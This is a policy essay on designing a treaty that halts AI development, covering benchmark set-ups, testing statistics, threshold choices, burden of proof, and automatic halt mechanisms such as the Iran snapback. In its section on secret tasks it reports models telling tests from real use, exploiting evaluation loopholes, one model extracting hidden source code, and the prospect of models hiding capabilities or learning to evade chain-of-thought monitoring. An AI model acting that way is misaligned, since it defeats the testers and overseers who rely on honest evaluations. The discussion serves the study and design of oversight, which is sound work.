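With a threshold of 70 percent, every run in the right-hand column would trigger a halt and no run in the left-hand column would. With a threshold of 50 percent, the Standard harness would trigger a halt only at the three highest settings. A $20,000 spending cap would also have ruled out the lower scores, since each set of Standard runs cost more than $26,000, while four of the six Provider Adapter sets cost less than $20,000.

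Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued that the official set-up understated the abilities of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A video in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model solving all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI wanted a high score, but a company facing a halt would want a low one and would have good reason to defend the Standard harness, which it could do without saying anything false. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features that its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

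A halt protocol has to specify which set-up's score counts, because the same model can score above the threshold in one set-up and below it in another. A malicious user would use the best software available, so the Provider Adapter score is more relevant. A simple rule would be to test the model in every set-up on an agreed list and use the highest score.

The protocol should also prevent comparisons between scores from different set-ups. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 percent for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. A rival state that wanted to show a sudden jump in capability could make such a mismatched comparison on purpose.

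Software does not always matter this much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Gringras of six frontier models in four configurations, which found only small effects on safety scores when the test format stayed the same. But drafters cannot know which future tests will be sensitive to the software, so they have to fix it for all of them.

### False triggers by chance

Two teams that follow the same protocol can still get different scores, because a model does not solve the same tasks every time and each set of tasks is only a sample. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the threshold is 25 passes. A model's true pass rate is 45 percent, meaning that it would solve 45 percent of an endless supply of similar tasks. It should not trigger the halt. The probability that it does is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 25, 26 and so on up to 50 passes:

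P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 25 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 50. This comes to 0.284, so the model would trigger a halt by luck in about 28 percent of tests. The reverse error is also common, since a model with a true pass rate of 55 percent would escape about 20 percent of the time. Four times as many tasks reduce both errors:

| | 50 tasks, threshold 25 | 200 tasks, threshold 100 |
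|---|---|---|
| True rate 45 percent, test triggers a halt | 28 percent | 9 percent |
| True rate 55 percent, test clears the model | 20 percent | 7 percent |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If many of the 200 tasks require the same trick, they provide less information than the table suggests.

Larger samples matter even more when the dangerous behaviour is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in every thousand cases still has a 73 percent chance of getting through a 313-prompt test without giving one. Testers need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5 percent. A protocol that clears a model because "no dangerous output" appeared therefore has to specify the number of prompts tested.

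### Repeated tests and stopping rules

A developer tests several versions of a model during training, and a treaty body would probably do the same. If it tests five versions that all have a true pass rate of 45 percent, using 50 fresh tasks each time, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.716⁵, or 81 percent. With 200 tasks per test, the chance is 37 percent. Retests can also favour the developer. If a model has a true pass rate of 55 percent, its home state may ask for up to five tests, and a single score below the threshold clears it. With 50 tasks per test, the model would be cleared 67 percent of the time under these rules. The protocol therefore has to fix how many tests there will be and how to combine their results.

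Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they watch a trial's results as patients join and may want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. The 1976 paper *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* describes a hypothetical three-year trial of two equally good treatments. Researchers check the results every six months and publish if they find a difference that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. By the paper's estimate, they would announce a difference that did not exist in about 15 percent of such trials. Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, give the risk of such a false finding as 8 percent for two checks, 14 percent for five and 25 percent for twenty.

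The remedy is to set stricter limits for the early checks before the trial begins. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares three common sets of limits for a trial with five checks. At every check, Pocock's method requires a result that chance would produce less than about 1.6 percent of the time. Peto's sets that limit at 0.1 percent for the first four checks and 5 percent for the last. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very strict and relaxes to about 4 percent at the last check.

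A trial may need only a few more patients to allow for these checks. The protocol for a French trial of kidney treatment in intensive care, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, set significance thresholds of 0.15 percent after 90 deaths, 1.81 percent after 180 and 4.37 percent after 270. The two extra checks raised the planned number of patients from 546 to 560.

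A testing body could likewise fix a total risk of false triggers and divide it among the planned tests. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* proposes a similar scheme, in which every audit uses up part of a fixed allowance for error once it starts, even if nobody completes it. Testers would then gain nothing by abandoning a test that was going badly.

But strict limits on false triggers also make tests more likely to miss dangerous models. Keeping the risk of a false trigger to about 5 percent over five tests leaves about 1 percent for each test. With 50 tasks, a model would then have to pass 32 to trigger a halt, and a model with a true pass rate of 55 percent would do so only 13 percent of the time. With 200 tasks, the threshold would be 107 passes, and the same model would reach it about 69 percent of the time. Drug trials use these limits mainly to avoid approving a useless treatment.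 A halt rule also has to catch dangerous models, so a treaty body would probably have to pay for large tests.

Ciolino and colleagues also advise the independent boards that monitor trials to treat stopping limits as guidance, because a board should consider everything else it knows about the trial. This advice is reasonable for a board with no stake in the outcome, but it fits a halt agreement less well. A council of member states does have a stake, and if its limits were only guidance, it could decide each case as it liked.

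### What registration did in medicine

Since about 2000, medical researchers have increasingly had to register a trial's primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the treatment, before they publish. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements against heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later.

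All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have reported a success. If a halt test measures several skills, a home state or its rival would have the same choice unless the protocol fixes in advance which measure counts.

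Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Their sample is small, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary care improved, for example, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes. The fall is still consistent with researchers having previously chosen their best results.

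Registering a plan does not ensure that researchers keep to it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Researchers had declared 97 primary outcomes beforehand and reported 74 of them correctly. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the additions. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that called for a correction. *COMPare* counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers declared the change, so the problem was that they did not disclose their changes.

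Five journals received letters about 58 trials that had breached reporting guidelines the journals endorsed. They published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. A later review of 89 articles, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), estimated that between 29 and 37 percent of studies differ from their registration on at least one primary outcome. It also mentions an experiment in which journals gave peer reviewers information about the registration, with no detectable effect.

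A registered plan makes departures visible, but someone still has to compare the plan with the result and have the power to reject the result. In medicine that was the journals' job, and they had little to lose by ignoring it. The members of a halt agreement would have more reason to check each other. For their checks to have an effect, the treaty would have to specify that a score obtained by departing from the protocol is invalid and that testers must rerun the test.

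### Keeping the tasks secret and the rules fixed

Test designers often keep tasks private so that companies cannot train their models to pass them. A company that fears a halt could instead train its model to fail those particular tasks.

ARC Prize has a public set of games and a "semi-private" set, which it used for Astra's main scores. Private tasks become less secret with use, because the developer receives every question if testers run the model on the developer's computers. A testing body would therefore need a large pool of tasks. It would draw some at random for each test and retire them afterwards. It would also have to replace some tasks because they became too easy as models improved.

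Outsiders have to trust whoever holds secret tasks, but a cryptographic fingerprint can at least show them that nobody changed the questions or the scoring after seeing the results. The testing body puts the whole protocol into one file, including the questions, the answers and the scoring program, and adds a long random number. It then runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as the fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file with the same one. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents against the string. The body publishes the string before it tests any model. Afterwards it shows the file to inspectors from every member state, who run the same calculation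 and check that the strings match.

Researchers already do something similar with Git, a system that tracks changes to files and identifies each version by such a string. The team behind the physics test mentioned above locked its criteria in Git so that any later change would show in the history. But whoever controls a Git history can rewrite it, so a treaty body should deposit the string with every member state.

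A fingerprint proves only that a file has not changed since a certain date. The questions might still be poor or have been leaked. A dishonest body could publish the fingerprints of five protocols and later reveal the one that gave the answer it wanted, so the treaty should allow only one fingerprint for each planned test. To guard against favouritism in the questions, the two leading states could each write half of the pool. After both had published their fingerprints, a public lottery could choose the tasks. If a state leaked its half to its own company, the model's results on the two halves would probably differ, which would be a reason to investigate.

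None of this prevents a model from noticing that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. The model also extracted hidden source code, which shows that testers have to keep secrets from the model as well as from the company.

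Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work, and they can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR had access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol and approved of OpenAI's decision not to penalize the model for what it wrote there, since penalties might teach it to hide its intentions. But METR warned that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. It added that an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

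The protocol can treat high and low scores differently, because a model that knows it is being tested may hide a capability it has but can hardly fake one it lacks, unless it cheats or has seen the tasks. If testers have ruled out both, a score above the threshold is good evidence of the capability even when the model knew it was being tested. A low score from a model that was reasoning about the test is weak evidence of safety, so the protocol could specify that such a score never clears a model on its own.

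## Fixing the threshold

A score from an agreed protocol triggers nothing until somebody compares it with a threshold. A good threshold leaves no room to dispute whether a model has reached it, and it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Thresholds that do well on one of these criteria tend to do badly on the other.

| Kind of threshold | Example | What a state can still dispute | How closely it tracks danger |
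|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁴ operations | How to count some operations | Loosely |
| Test score | 25 passes in 50 tasks | Little, given a fixed protocol | Only as well as the tasks resemble the danger |
| Described capability | Can coach a novice to make a weapon | Almost every word | Closely |
| Record of incidents | Two break-ins by AI agents in a year | Who was responsible | Very closely, but after the event |
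| Combination | Three of five warning signs | Whichever sign is decisive | Often better than any one sign |

### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that limits it. The paper's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using their existing models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

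A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so a compute threshold can stop a dangerous model before it exists, whereas a test can only find the danger afterwards. Inspectors can also check the number by monitoring chips. The draft would ban clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A cluster of that size would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

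*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, also by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, explains the choice of numbers. Compute tracks capability only roughly, because better data and algorithms produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. By one estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. The team compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the ban to start below the computation used to train the leading models of 2025, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the computation the limit allows.

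Although such a threshold is hard to dispute, it is not hard to change. The draft agreement lets its members change the thresholds after it takes effect. An executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China, governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues deliberately limit how many parties are needed to modify it. A government whose company wanted a larger run could not deny the count, but it could offer the other member something in return for a higher limit.

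### Describing the danger

States have little to dispute about a test score once they agree on the protocol, but the score is useful only if models that pass the test are also dangerous outside it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from the dangers and asks what test would reveal each one. It lists six "tripwires", capabilities that should lead to costly safeguards, and to a delay if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

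| Tripwire | A demanding test for it |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising several modest state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt work that normally takes top experts |
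| Raising a modest state cyber programme to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists attempt difficult attacks on partners who have consented |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Researchers who look for flaws use the model, and testers see whether they find more |
| Dramatically increasing what professional persuasion achieves per dollar | An AI campaign competes with traditional methods in a randomized experiment |
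| Doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | The model attempts tasks from real AI research, and developers track the pace of improvement |

Karnofsky chose capabilities that might appear fairly soon and that require safeguards nobody could put together at the last moment. He also looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

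Three of the six descriptions depend on the word "dramatic" or "dramatically", which a home state could contest as easily as "unacceptable risk". Karnofsky usually gave illustrative figures for such words and invited each user to adjust them to its own risk tolerance. A company can do that alone, but parties to a treaty would have to agree on one figure. His list at least narrows the argument to a few numbers that states can settle before any model comes close to the thresholds.

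Karnofsky also proposed limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within a year or so. A model that passed one might still lack the dangerous capability, but no better test would be available to find out. He argues that one should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. A treaty could make this a rule, so that a home state could not respond to a high score by asking for another kind of test.

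### Incidents and warning signs

States could also agree to halt after a certain number of incidents, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems without permission. An incident is better evidence than a test because it happened in the real world. But this threshold offers no protection from a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe. A government could also blame the person using the model. And a company that reported its incidents honestly would come closer to a halt than one that hid them. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could supply part of the record, but each government would be reporting evidence against its own companies.

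Several imperfect signs can work better together. Wagman's list of early warnings could become a rule that a halt begins when three of five signs appear. Suppose that each sign appears in 70 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, in 20 percent of harmless ones, and that the signs are independent. The chance that a dangerous model shows at least three is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

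| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 70 percent | 20 percent |
| Any one of five | 99.8 percent | 67 percent |
| Three of five | 84 percent | 6 percent |
| All five | 17 percent | 0.03 percent |

The three-of-five rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single sign. The advantage shrinks if the signs tend to appear together, as they might when a single improvement makes a model better at both biology and hacking. The rule also gives less protection from lobbying than it seems to, because when exactly three signs are present, a home state can prevent a halt by discrediting only one of them. In the example, 37 percent of the dangerous models that trigger the halt show exactly three signs. Each sign therefore needs its own fixed threshold and protocol.

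### What experts prefer

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University surveyed experts in September and October 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 379 people, and the 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores.

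| Kind of threshold | It should exist | Crossing it should have a firm consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.28 | Not reported |
| Capability, allowing for safeguards | 1.13 | 0.83 (pause if adequate safeguards are impossible) |
| Red line, a capability that no safeguard excuses | 1.01 | 1.27 (pause) |
| Estimated probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | 0.00 (strict rule, such as no deployment) |

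The experts supported a pause most strongly when the threshold left no room to argue that safeguards were good enough. They were neutral about strict rules based on estimated risk, mainly because they thought the methods for estimating risk were unreliable. They agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), but gave some support to using it to pick models for closer examination (0.68). Private-sector respondents leaned against using it to pick models (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). The EU's AI Act uses compute for this purpose, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

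The respondents' second-strongest agreement was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, by governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include both as well as academics and civil society (1.08). This counts somewhat against a threshold that Washington and Beijing negotiate in private. Respondents also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues took to mean frequently updated, although they concede that the term may have confused people. If respondents did mean that, they would want the threshold reopened regularly, which would give governments regular chances to lobby.

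About 61 percent of the respondents lived in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey gives little evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. It also had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

### Where to put the line

A threshold can fail in two ways. As the MIRI Technical Governance Team puts it, a line that is too low leaves a huge amount of value on the table, and a line that is too high is very dangerous. Let F be the cost of a needless halt, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of halting is (1 − p)F, because the halt is needless only if the model is harmless. The expected cost of continuing is pM. Halting is therefore better when

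pM > (1 − p)F,

which is the same as

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a needless halt costs $5 billion (F) and a missed danger costs $100 billion (M). The threshold, F/(F + M), is then 5/105, or 4.8 percent. A state with these costs should halt a model that is 90 percent likely to be harmless, because the remaining 10 percent chance of danger is above the threshold.

If a second state's own company would have to stop, and its F is five times larger, its threshold is 5/(5 + 20), or 20 percent. The two states agree when the probability is below 4.8 percent or above 20 percent. At 10 percent, the first wants a halt and the second does not, even though they accept the same evidence and expect the same damage from a catastrophe. A rival that gains from a halt has a negative F, so it wants one however small the probability of danger is.

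More testing resolves such a disagreement only if it moves the probability out of the disputed range. A treaty can resolve it by setting one threshold for every state. If the states with F of 1 and 5 give each other's losses equal weight, their combined F is 6 and their combined M is 40, so the threshold is 6/46, or 13 percent. Each state would sometimes dislike the result, but neither could choose its own threshold after learning the probability.

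The states would still have to agree on p, and no test directly measures the probability of danger. Drafters would have to convert 13 percent into something testers can observe, such as a number of passes, and governments would fight over the conversion.

The threshold also depends on whether a halt prevents the harm. If an outside developer would probably reach the same capability soon, a halt might avert only half the expected damage. M is then effectively 10, and the two thresholds rise from 4.8 and 20 percent to 9 and 33 percent. An agreement that binds every leading developer can therefore justify a lower threshold than a promise by one company. The formula also helps explain MIRI's caution. If M is a thousand times F, as it might be when the danger is extinction, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and it makes sense to ban many models that are almost certainly harmless.

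### Who has to prove what

Because testers can only estimate the probability, a treaty also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when they are unsure. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which developers must show that their systems are safe, while Righetti assumes that regulators must show that the systems are dangerous. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever nobody can show either.

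Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, calls this gap the "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his own name. He means the range where there is neither a good case that risks are low nor a widely convincing case that they are high. He thinks it could be vast and expects companies to be in it for a long time.

Easy tests lead straight into it. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that 95 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass a quick biology test. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 1.4 percent, and both states in the earlier example would let it continue. If it passes, the chance rises to

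(0.10 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.15,

which is above one state's line and below the other's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against the theft of its models and their use for chemical or biological weapons. According to Karnofsky's post, it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) likewise reports that its models passed most of the quick tests, which ruled out a strong argument for safety but did not show danger.

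Anthropic had thus applied the stricter burden of proof to itself, but the consequence was only safeguards that it could introduce at reasonable cost. If safeguards cost a tenth as much as a needless halt and work equally well, the formula sets their threshold at 0.5 percent instead of 4.8 percent. The episode is good evidence that a company will act on doubt when doing so costs little, but only weak evidence that it would stop training for the same reason. OpenAI faced a similar doubt in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level.

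### An expensive study that left the question open

Karnofsky mentions a well-resourced randomized trial that had not settled the matter, but he does not name it. He very probably meant the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Anthropic's announcement, published on the same day as his post, links the phrase "extensive wet-lab trial" to that paper, and the paper's acknowledgements list four Anthropic employees who helped. Karnofsky calls the results "forthcoming", which fits less well because the paper is dated six days before his post, but he may have written the sentence earlier.

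The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. One group had only the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

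The models may still have helped. The group with AI help did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

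Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds. The trial would then miss a dangerous model 64 percent of the time, and it would find nothing for a harmless one about 95 percent of the time. A state that began with the 15 percent from the quick test would lower its estimate to

(0.15 × 0.64)/(0.15 × 0.64 + 0.85 × 0.95) = 0.11.

After eight weeks in a laboratory, the two states in the example would still disagree.

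The outcome would have depended on who had the burden of proof. For 4 successes in 77, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 to 13 percent. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, one of Karnofsky's readings of a "substantial" chance. If the developer has to show safety, the upper end must be below 10 percent. It is not, so the model is halted. If the regulator has to show danger, the lower end must be above 10 percent. It is not, so work continues. The internet group's interval runs from 3 to 14 percent, so an ordinary search engine would also have failed the stricter rule. A treaty should therefore set its threshold on the difference that the model makes, not on the success rate alone.

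Even careful researchers could not fix every threshold in advance. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, but later cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made the change before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one. Treaty testers who have to correct a threshold could work under the same restriction.

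The trial was also slow to produce results. It ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February. Anthropic notes that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The burden of proof affects how quickly anyone tries to finish them. If a halt requires proof of danger, a home state benefits from small, slow trials, which seldom prove anything. If the developer must instead prove safety before work continues, it has reason to pay for a larger, faster trial. If 7 of 140 people using the model had succeeded, roughly the same success rate in a group nearly twice as large, the upper end of the interval would have been just under 10 percent.

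For industry-wide rules, Karnofsky favours putting the burden of proof on developers, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drug companies. Developers would have to make the case that risks are low but could choose how to make it. That freedom suits a regulator who can weigh different kinds of evidence, but in a treaty between rivals it would let a developer's home state make a new argument for each model. A treaty could keep the burden on the developer and still fix the test, the sample size and the deadline for the result.

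## Making the halt follow automatically

Even a test with a fixed threshold, burden of proof and deadline produces only a finding, which somebody must still turn into an order to stop. A home state that has lost the argument about the score can try again to prevent the halt at this stage. Treaty drafters can reduce that opportunity slightly by obliging governments to meet and discuss the finding, or remove most of it by requiring chips that stop working automatically.

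### Five degrees of automation

| What follows a finding that a model has crossed the threshold | Who must act for the halt to start | Who can block it | What a determined state does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members must meet | Enough members to vote for a halt | Any group that can withhold those votes | Asks for further study |
| A technical body recommends a halt | The home state | The home state | Takes note and carries on |
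| The halt takes effect unless members vote it down | The home state's officials, who enforce it | A large coalition | Seeks votes, or denies that the finding was valid |
| The halt takes effect and no vote can stop it | The home state's officials, who enforce it | Nobody with legal authority | Fails to enforce it, or leaves the treaty |
| Chips stop unless keyholders renew a licence | Nobody | Enough keyholders to renew the licence | Finds chips without the lock |

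A duty to meet at least sets a date, so a government that wants to ignore a finding has to do so in front of the others. A recommendation puts a technical opinion on record. In both cases, training continues until somebody acts to stop it.

Under reverse voting, a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it. European fines for excessive deficits and US sanctions for nuclear tests have used versions of it. Suppose a council has 12 members and needs 8 votes for any decision. If the council has to vote to impose a halt, the home state can block it with 5 votes, its own and 4 others. If the council has to vote to stop a halt, the home state needs 8 votes, its own and 7 others. If stopping the halt requires unanimity, the home state needs all 11 other members, including the rival whose company is catching up. A small state that abstains to avoid offending anybody helps the home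 state when the vote is to impose a halt, but helps keep the halt in place when the vote is to stop it.

The treaty drafts mix these degrees. Scholefield and colleagues' pause allows no vote. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on the largest training runs, which needs no finding, and a medium-sized run could not start until American and Chinese inspectors had both approved it in writing. If worrying capabilities appeared during such a run, the treaty's technical body could order a pause. But any member of the executive council can veto the body's decisions, so as drafted, the government whose company was training the model could cancel the pause. The head of the technical body can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A company's home government that disliked a tighter limit would therefore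 only have to wait a month.

Drafters also have to choose what happens if the authority does not respond. *Article IV* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about the risk of extinction from AI, is another version of the same article. It lets a training run start if the authority has not responded within 30 days, though the authority can extend the period by giving notice. A government that wanted its company to train would therefore benefit from keeping the authority too short-staffed to give notice. Under Scher and colleagues' wording, a missing signature would delay the run instead.

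With a technical lock, a halt does not depend on the home state's officials. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, list several possible mechanisms, including operating limits built into chips, hardware that shuts down a large cluster automatically, and offline licensing. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop running when its digital licence expired, whether or not an inspector was present. They concede that not all of the hardware changes are ready for use. Finke describes a related arrangement in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key, but he plans for a world without it.

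A lock like this halts training whenever cooperation breaks down, whatever the reason. Suppose the United States and China must both renew the licence every month, and each has a 1 percent chance each time of refusing over an unrelated matter, such as a trade dispute. The chance of at least one such halt in five years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. If any three of five keyholders could renew the licence, the chance would fall below 0.1 percent, provided that their refusals were independent. But a home state that wanted to keep a dangerous run going would then need only two other keyholders to agree.

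### The Iran snapback

Diplomats have already tried reverse voting on a matter of security between great powers. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions in return. A Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Under those rules, any one of the five could veto a resolution to bring the sanctions back if Iran broke the deal.

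Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, dealt with this through a procedure known as the snapback. A state that thinks another has broken the deal first takes its complaint to a joint commission and other dispute procedures, which can last up to 35 days according to the organization Security Council Report (2025). If the state is still not satisfied, it can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

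The permanent members keep their vetoes, but they now vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief instead of whether to reimpose the sanctions. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains that a single permanent member can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the relief. Under paragraph 12 of the resolution, the sanctions also return if the draft gets too few votes or the Council adopts no draft at all, so stalling would not have helped Iran either.

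The drafters made the sanctions return automatically but let a single state trigger the process. That state only has to notify the Council of a problem that it "believes" to be significant, and no inspector or judge has to agree. France or Britain could therefore have restored the sanctions alone, by sending the notification and then vetoing the relief. Under an AI treaty, a rival with the same two powers could stop the leading state's industry whenever it liked. Reverse voting is only safe in such a treaty if the finding that triggers the halt comes from a testing body that neither state controls.

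Countries even disputed who could send the notification. The resolution gives the right to any "participant State" in the deal, and the United States left the deal in May 2018. Sievers and Daws report that John Bolton, President Trump's former National Security Adviser, argued that the United States could still use the procedure, while the Europeans said it had lost the right by leaving. The United States sent a notification anyway in August 2020, but nearly all the other Council members refused to recognize it, and the UN did not treat the sanctions as restored. An AI treaty should name the bodies that can start a halt and specify what happens to that right when a state withdraws.

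Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire. According to a separate briefing by Security Council Report (2025), South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September but delayed the vote while Iran negotiated with the three European countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records 4 votes for continued relief, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, 9 against and 2 abstentions. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

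Reversing the question almost certainly changed the outcome. If the same nine governments had supported an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, it would have had exactly the votes it needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

The automatic rule did not end the bargaining, though. Britain told the Council that it had offered Iran an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension without these conditions. A state that can start an automatic process can demand concessions for not starting it. A rival with the right to start an AI halt, for example, could ask for chips or tariff cuts.

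### A legal result without compliance

Britain told the Security Council that the snapback was completed on 28 September 2025 and that six earlier resolutions are back in force, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia and China say that the three European states had no right to start the procedure and that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how the dispute then spread to every body supposed to supervise the sanctions.

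| What the sanctions need | How members decide | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions themselves | They return unless the Council votes to continue relief | Britain, France, Germany and the United States say they are in force; Russia, China and Iran deny it |
| A Council meeting on the subject | Procedural vote, with no veto | The March meeting went ahead by 11 votes to 2 |
| Reports by the sanctions committee | Consensus | Russia and China objected in March and June |
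| Additions to the sanctions list | Consensus | The committee did not approve a US proposal |
| Experts to monitor breaches | Consensus to appoint them, and a resolution to renew their mandate | The committee did not approve the eight nominees, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal |

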